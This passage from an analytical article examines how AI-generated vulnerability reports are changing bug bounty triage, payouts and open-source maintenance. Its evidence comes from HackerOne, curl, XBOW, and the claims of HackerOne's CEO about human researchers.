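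Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, described the same pattern in *Needle problem?* (2026). He wrote that AI had made sending a report almost effortless, and that signal and noise had both increased tenfold. That is far more than any increase HackerOne has reported and is probably a loose estimate.

In April HackerOne cited its figures when it launched h1 Validation, in which AI agents and human experts identify which of a customer's findings an attacker could exploit and then explain how to fix them.

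### Priority, identity checks and automatic closures

Between April and June, HackerOne tightened the settings that let customers require researchers to have a minimum track record. It also changed its code of conduct to hold researchers responsible for a report's quality even if a tool wrote the first draft. A system called TriageOne Smart Routing began sending each report to a suitable analyst, taking into account the report's severity and the researcher's past accuracy.

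In a July opinion article for Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026), Sprague defended using past accuracy to set priority. Researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and original findings now go first, and she acknowledged that everyone else waits longer. She thought this fair only if good newcomers can climb quickly and researchers can see their standing, rebuild it, and keep it if someone wrongly closes a report. A newcomer's first report may still wait behind weaker ones from established researchers, although a critical flaw should move up because of its severity.

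From July to September, HackerOne made identity verification compulsory for anyone submitting to a bug bounty programme. Its vulnerability disclosure programmes, which usually pay nothing, stayed open to all. Hai's agents also began closing reports that were plainly spam, duplicates, not applicable or "informative" (needing no security fix). If the researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it.

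According to Lee's November update, the third quarter was the busiest on record, with 130 percent more reports than a year earlier and 22 percent more than in the second quarter. In October, HackerOne validated 92 percent of new critical reports within 24 hours. By then, agents were handling close to half of all reports.

Human analysts still have a lot to do. If 100 reports became 230 and agents took half, analysts would have 115, more than the whole load a year before, and the agents would have taken the easy ones. HackerOne has been hiring more triage staff. Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on simple verdicts, but gives no error rates. He also says the signal-to-noise ratio is improving, but doesn't give the share of reports that are valid, so the March calculation above can't be repeated for the autumn. The 24-hour figure covers only critical reports, so it gives little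 indication of how long a newcomer with a medium-severity flaw has to wait.

### What happened at curl

The best-documented complaints come from the makers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said in May 2025 that AI slop was in effect a denial-of-service attack on his team. He began banning people who sent it and wrote, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, that he had yet to see one valid report made with AI help.

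The curl project had run a bounty with HackerOne since April 2019 and ended it on 31 January 2026. It said in its notice that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. Stenberg's team also left HackerOne for GitHub, which hosts curl's code, but could not publish rejected reports there, and its members could not write private notes to one another. The team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards, as Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026).

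Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the slop had stopped being a problem by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI. Many of the others described ordinary bugs that were worth fixing. A credible report takes longer to judge than an obviously false one, and the team was soon exhausted. It refused all vulnerability reports in July, and no emergency arose. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

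The reports came back, and one weekend in October brought about ten a day. The team then decided that from 26 October researchers should report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and only high and critical ones privately on HackerOne. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90 percent of submissions in recent years had fallen below high severity. Most of curl's reports would therefore bypass HackerOne. Stenberg accepted that attackers would see minor flaws a little sooner because more people could help assess and fix them.

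In April Stenberg guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By mid-November the team had confirmed 81. curl's experience supports Sprague's claim that AI is turning up more real flaws, but also shows that accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. curl is not a typical HackerOne customer, since it pays nothing and anyone can run an AI tool on its public code. Lee says programmes with open-source code in scope have had especially high volumes and many duplicates. But companies with paid schemes have had trouble too. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July, as Hale reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

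### Fixing as the bottleneck

Sprague's case for human researchers starts from the claim that flaws have become easier to find but not to deal with. She told McKinsey that a report passes through many people before the flaw is fixed, and that work piles up at each handover. She returned to the theme in a September TechRadar article, *AI floods security teams with findings* (Sprague, 2026).

The main evidence is HackerOne's *Security Research Report* (2026), which combines two surveys with platform data from July 2025 to June 2026, including 92,194 valid reports. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of valid reports still open rose by 131 percent, even though the average time to resolve a critical flaw fell by 61 percent. Of the 111 security leaders surveyed, 70 percent said that confirmed findings were arriving faster than their teams could fix them. The leaders worked at organisations with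 at least $100 million in revenue, and not all were HackerOne customers.

The growing backlog is good evidence for her claim. The figures for repair speed are harder to interpret. HackerOne said in April that remediation had improved by only 19 percent in a year, while Sprague said in July that the time to fix critical flaws had fallen by roughly 70 percent over the past year. These figures may cover different severities or periods. An average resolution time also usually leaves out unresolved flaws, so a team that fixes every new flaw within a week but ignores fifty old ones would still have a low average.

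In July Sprague was more specific about the delay. She blamed the steps before the repair, in which someone confirms the flaw, judges what it threatens and decides who should deal with it, rather than the repair itself. This matches Stenberg's experience. According to his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his team takes hours to days to assess a report, but the fix is usually quick once they have confirmed a flaw (Stenberg, 2026).

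### What researchers earn

Sprague expects programmes to pay less for routine findings and more for complex ones. She also argues that AI is not pushing researchers out, because payouts would be falling if it were. Researchers earned more than $47 million through HackerOne in the first half of 2026. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, a Help Net Security interview published in November (Zorz, 2026), she said that payouts had risen 26 percent and that growth had sped up in the third quarter.

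Growth was slower over the full year. HackerOne paid out $89.1 million in the twelve months to June 2026, about 10 percent more than the $81 million it had reported the year before, which was itself a rise of 13 percent. If both totals run from July to June and count the same programmes, payouts in the second half of 2025 were about $42 million, slightly less than the $44 million of a year earlier, and the whole increase came in the first half of 2026.

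Payouts also rose more slowly than submissions, by 26 percent compared with 76 percent. With the share of valid reports steady, the average payment per valid report would have fallen by about 28 percent. This is a rough estimate, because the periods don't quite match and some programmes pay nothing, but it fits her prediction that easy findings will earn less.

Human researchers are not necessarily safe. HackerOne pays whoever submits the finding, even if an AI agent did most of the work, so total payouts could keep rising while human skill mattered less. Sprague told McKinsey that nearly 90 percent of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models, the most advanced available. She concedes that the gains are uneven, and HackerOne's totals do not show how many people shared the money or how much a typical researcher earned.

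She also expects AI to create work, because companies keep deploying AI systems that need testing. Valid reports of flaws in AI systems rose 222 percent in two years, and the number of programmes that include them doubled.

### Business logic and consequences

Sprague told Zorz that AI is good at finding familiar types of bugs at scale but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works. Her examples were a refund process that people can abuse and an approval step they can bypass. A tester has to know what the process is for to spot such a business logic flaw. She also thinks people are better at judging how much a flaw would harm the organisation and whether to fix it first. She declined to "put a date on" how long this advantage will last.

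She supported this with the report's survey of 408 active HackerOne researchers. Of these, 72 percent named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68 percent said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. The survey is decent evidence of where researchers are putting their effort, but it does not compare them with AI on the same systems, and it leaves out researchers who had already quit.

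XBOW, an autonomous AI tester, reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking in summer 2025 and then topped the global one, as Waisman wrote in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025). It submitted more than 1,000 reports in a few months. The findings were fully automated, but staff reviewed them before submission to comply with HackerOne's rules, according to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*. The company behind it then turned to testing customers' software before release. HackerOne has since updated its rankings to recognise AI-assisted groups as well as individuals.

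XBOW could take first place without being better than the best people at every kind of flaw. It says it checked for cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, by having an automated browser visit the page. If the planted code ran, the flaw was real. A refund rule has no such simple test, because a program would first need to know what the shop meant to allow. XBOW's success is therefore compatible with Sprague's claim, though it shows that the work she calls routine was already enough to outrank every human on the list.

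The distinction between routine and complex work is also changing. In November, Sprague listed combining several harmless-looking behaviours to take over an account among the things AI does less reliably. But in May she had told McKinsey that models could now chain multiple vulnerabilities into a working attack. An account takeover that depends on a company's own procedures may well be harder, but chaining vulnerabilities is no longer something only people can do.

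The curl project offers a more direct test of how well AI judges a bug's consequences. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent the project 45 reports of vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so the suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their bar for a low-severity vulnerability, which partly explains why they confirmed so few. Even so, the tool was much better at finding bugs than at judging how serious they were.

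Curl's own maintainers made that judgement, though, not outside researchers of the kind HackerOne pays. Stenberg noted in *ignore the slop* (2026) that human reporters are also bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability. So the curl example supports keeping people who know the software well in the process, but it is weaker support for paying a large group of outsiders.

### Shared blind spots

In her July article, Sprague also argues that a check is worth more when the checker is independent of whoever did the work. This argument does not depend on people being cleverer than AI. If one model writes, reviews and approves the code, the flaws it can't detect will remain. And if a whole industry relies on the same few models, everyone may miss the same flaws, which a capable attacker can then look for. She wants the review to come from "a different model, a different method or a different mind".

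Sprague's claim that the models share blind spots is plausible but unproven, because she infers it from their similar training. A proper test would require running several models on software with known flaws and comparing what each one missed.

At curl, Stenberg gets duplicate reports because several people run the same tools, which suggests that those tools tend to find the same flaws. But different teams keep finding new flaws in the same code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) writes that engineers at Aisle, a security company, used its AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than anyone else ever had. Three weeks after curl released Aisle's audit, Anthropic's scanner found the five described above. Either the tools miss different flaws or newer tools can find flaws that older ones can't, and both would make the problem less severe than Sprague suggests.

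Her remedy could also work with less human labour than the article's title implies, because a different method can be an ordinary program. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on XBOW, credits its success to checking findings with fixed, rule-based tests and warns against trusting a language model that reports a vulnerability. XBOW's browser check, which involves no human, is independent review in Sprague's sense.

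### Her commercial interest and the AI risks she discusses

HackerOne makes money from both human researchers and AI agents, and Sprague's argument favours both. If validation is the bottleneck, customers need h1 Validation. If AI models miss the same flaws, customers need a varied group of researchers, and if AI finds routine flaws cheaply, they should buy agentic testing before attackers use AI to find those flaws. This commercial interest doesn't make her wrong, but most of her numbers come from HackerOne's own platform and surveys, and outsiders can't check them.

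Stijn Jans, chief executive of HackerOne's competitor Intigriti, also expects AI to take over the simplest work and says human researchers are essential "and will always be" in *CEO insights* (Jans, 2026). His agreement adds little, because Intigriti sells access to researchers too. Katie Moussouris, formerly HackerOne's chief policy officer, is less comfortable about AI. She told The Stack that security was the "canary in the coal mine" for AI taking over jobs, and urged researchers to fight to keep people in the process.

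The AI risks Sprague discusses are security risks. She told McKinsey that companies are deploying AI systems faster than they can secure them, that AI-written code still tends to be less secure than code written by people, and that attackers are quick to adopt the newest models. She thinks defenders are behind and will need time to catch up. She did not mention alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) or the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. In July she linked to a news report about OpenAI hacking another company, but only to show that models can find flaws and build attacks on their own. These pieces were all about finding and fixing software flaws, so her silence on alignment is weak evidence of what she thinks about it.
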